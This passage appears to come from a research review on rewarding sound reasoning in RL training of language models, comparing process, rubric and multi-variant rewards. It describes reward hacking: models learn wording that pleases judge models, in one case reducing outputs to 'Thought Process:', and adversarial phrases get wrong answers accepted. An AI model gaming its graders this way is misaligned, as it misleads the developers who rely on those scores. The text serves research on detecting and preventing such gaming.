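These studies measured different things. Wen and colleagues used a judge to assess whether the written reasoning was sound, Yu and colleagues tested whether the model used it, and *Spurious Rewards* reports final-answer scores. A model could write sound reasoning without using it, so Wen's and Yu's results can both be true.

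The two studies also used different models and tasks. Wen and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, most of which are hard to solve without working through the steps. Yu and colleagues got their main results from a model about a tenth of that size, on puzzles it could often solve directly. When accuracy on those puzzles rose a lot, the reasoning usually improved too, as Wen and colleagues would expect.

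Wen and colleagues also started with a Qwen2.5 model, so the results with random rewards are a reason for caution about their run. But their clearest gains were on the 2025 AIME, and memory is unlikely to explain those. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B couldn't complete the text of any of that exam's problems when given the first 60%. Training Wen and colleagues' starting model with random rewards, and having the same judge read its solutions, would show how much of the improvement depended on rewarding correct answers.

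### Rewarding the steps

Developers were comparing outcome grading with process grading in training before RLVR became common. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared them using a 70-billion-parameter model and the school math problems in GSM8K. Without a separate model to choose among solutions, the model was wrong 23.5% of the time when trained on final answers alone and 22.3% of the time when trained to imitate human-written solutions.

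The reasoning differed more. Under the best method that used only final answers, 12.4% of correct answers had a mistake in the reasoning, compared with 3.8% for a model that learned from human verdicts on individual steps. These rates are rough because the human readers often disagreed. They fall to 2.1% and 0.5% if both readers must have marked a mistake for it to count, and rise to 22.8% and 7.1% if one reader is enough.

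Uesato and colleagues closed much of the gap without labelling any steps. They trained a *reward model* to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Training a model to score highly on this reward model reduced the share of correct answers with mistakes in their reasoning to 5.5%. A bad step usually lowers the chance of a correct answer, which is probably why the reward model learned to recognise bad steps. This training would not teach it to give low scores to a trick that always worked on the training questions.

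Step labels are expensive. Uesato and colleagues collected them for 1,560 solutions, after discarding about 20% because the readers disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous.

### Training with rubrics

Mang and colleagues replaced the human readers with their rubric model, which had learned to mark solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems with the same settings, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for high marks.

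The main measure was verified pass@1024, which, like CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and its reasoning is sound. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained on answers scored 26.7% and the one trained on marks scored 62.6%. The model trained on marks also did better when only final answers counted, scoring 83.9% to the other's 57.9%.

Solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, ignored preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. But errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, because the model wrote longer solutions with more checks and sometimes made slips in them. The change is worthwhile if the aim is to avoid lucky answers, since a slip in a final check usually does no harm.

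Human readers found a smaller improvement. They judged the reasoning unsound in 33% of the second model's correct answers (153 of 457), compared with 38% of the first model's. Rubric training gave 304 sound solutions instead of 251. The gain on pass@1024 is much larger because that measure requires only one sound solution per problem.

The method depends on a stronger model. Mang and colleagues dropped every training problem for which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer, so they couldn't use the method on problems that Gemini couldn't solve. The marking model also stayed fixed while the model being trained improved, and they warn that it might undervalue new but valid arguments.

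Some developers already reward sound reasoning when training models for release. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that penalises correct answers reached through flawed or unsupported reasoning.

### Teaching the model to use its reasoning

Yu and colleagues tried giving the model a few good examples before RLVR. They chose eight puzzle types on which both of their measures had ended near zero, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write out the reasoning. They taught the model to imitate this text without the final answers, and then trained it as before. These are approximate averages at the end of training:

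| Examples before RLVR | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy stopped improving at about 30% without examples, but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. So the written reasoning could help on these puzzles, but the model hadn't discovered how by trial and error. In terms of the theorem, the examples probably raised *p*, the share of sound attempts, and made sound attempts more likely to succeed than unsound ones. The main difficulty is finding a person or a stronger model that can write good examples.

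They also tried adding a bonus to the usual reward during RLVR, equal to either the attempt's causal importance or its sufficiency. Rewarding either measure improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model might raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also calculated a stricter score that ignored restatements of the question, and that score improved too. The bonus gave the model no new information about how to solve a task, so it didn't reliably help with tasks the model almost never got right at the start.

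Neither bonus rewards *sound* reasoning. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes would earn both if it wrote out that step. At the weight Yu and colleagues preferred, a wrong answer that clearly follows from its reasoning earns as much as a correct answer with reasoning too vague to understand. Causal importance is also higher when the decisive step comes late, so a model could raise its score by delaying that step. These bonuses would make bad methods easier to find, but a developer would still need another way to discourage those methods.

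### Text that pleases the judge

Rewarding written reasoning pushes a model toward writing whatever the judge scores highly. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model was trained using another model that scored each step of its solutions. When researchers rephrased the solutions, 43% of the gain in scores disappeared, so that share of the gain came from wording. In a more extreme case, a judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

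Making the judge harder to fool helps for a while. In another experiment they review, researchers retrained a judge on phrases that had fooled it, which prevented all eight training failures seen earlier. A new search then found other phrases that got the retrained judges to accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

A judge can also become less reliable as the model it grades improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They measured this outside training, but a fixed judge could also miss more wrong answers during training as the model gets better at writing convincing solutions. Developers should therefore keep measuring the judge's errors on the model's latest outputs.

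*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that improves a proof-writing model and its verifier together. DeepSeek first trained the verifier to find faults in mathematical proofs. Since the verifier might earn rewards by inventing faults, a second check tests whether the faults it reports are real. The proof-writing model then earns rewards for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As its proofs become harder to check, the system uses more computation to check them and trains the verifier further on the resulting labels, without human marking.

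This approach deals with the problem of a fixed judge, and DeepSeek reports strong results in competition mathematics. It requires a lot of extra computation, because the system has to check proofs as well as write them. It could also miss errors that neither the writer nor the verifier recognises, especially if both learned from the same data. Occasional checks by people or a proof checker such as Lean would help find these errors.

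### Rewarding success on several variants

A developer can also make luck less profitable without judging the text, by giving the reward only if the model answers several versions of a question correctly. Suppose a sound method is right on 90% of versions, and guessing among four options is right on 25%. On one question, the sound method earns the reward 3.6 times as often. If the model must get four versions right, and its success on each is independent, the ratio becomes

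(0.9/0.25)⁴ = 0.6561/0.0039 ≈ 168.

If 30% of attempts use the sound method and the rest are guesses, guesses make up 39% of the rewarded attempts with one question but only 1.4% with four versions.

The versions must include at least one on which the bad method fails. Suppose a model applies the full leap-year rule but makes a mistake on 2% of years, so it gets all four years in a set right 92% of the time. A model that only divides by four, and does so without mistakes, gets all four right 97% of the time if the years are drawn at random from 1600 to 2399. Training would then favour the wrong rule. If every set included a year such as 1900 or 2100, dividing by four would never earn the reward.

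Helff and colleagues tested a version of this idea with their train puzzles. They trained a second copy of the same model, but checked each of its rules on a puzzle in which every train and car had a new name. A rule such as "A train is eastbound if it carries a red car" still works after the renaming, but a list of labels for train 0 and train 1 doesn't. With this check, use of the shortcut stayed close to zero throughout training. The check also took little compute, because the model wrote one rule and a program tested it twice. This is good evidence that the check works for puzzles of this kind, but Helff and colleagues didn't try it on ordinary mathematics problems, where the model would have to solve each version separately.

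For such problems, four versions take about four times as many attempts, and someone has to write them and work out the answers. The reward can also become too rare to learn from. If a sound method succeeds on only 30% of versions of a hard question, it gets all four right less than 1% of the time. Even if the model used that method in every attempt, a group of eight sets would have only a 6% chance of including one with all four right. With two versions per set, the chance of a fully correct set is 53%, so a developer could start with two and add more as the model improves.

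This kind of reward doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the text, so the model can't earn it by writing persuasively. But it also gives the model no reason to explain its method correctly, and how well it works depends on which versions of the problem are chosen. A model that made the two cancelling mistakes in the rhombus problem would earn the reward on every version with new numbers, unless someone also read its working.
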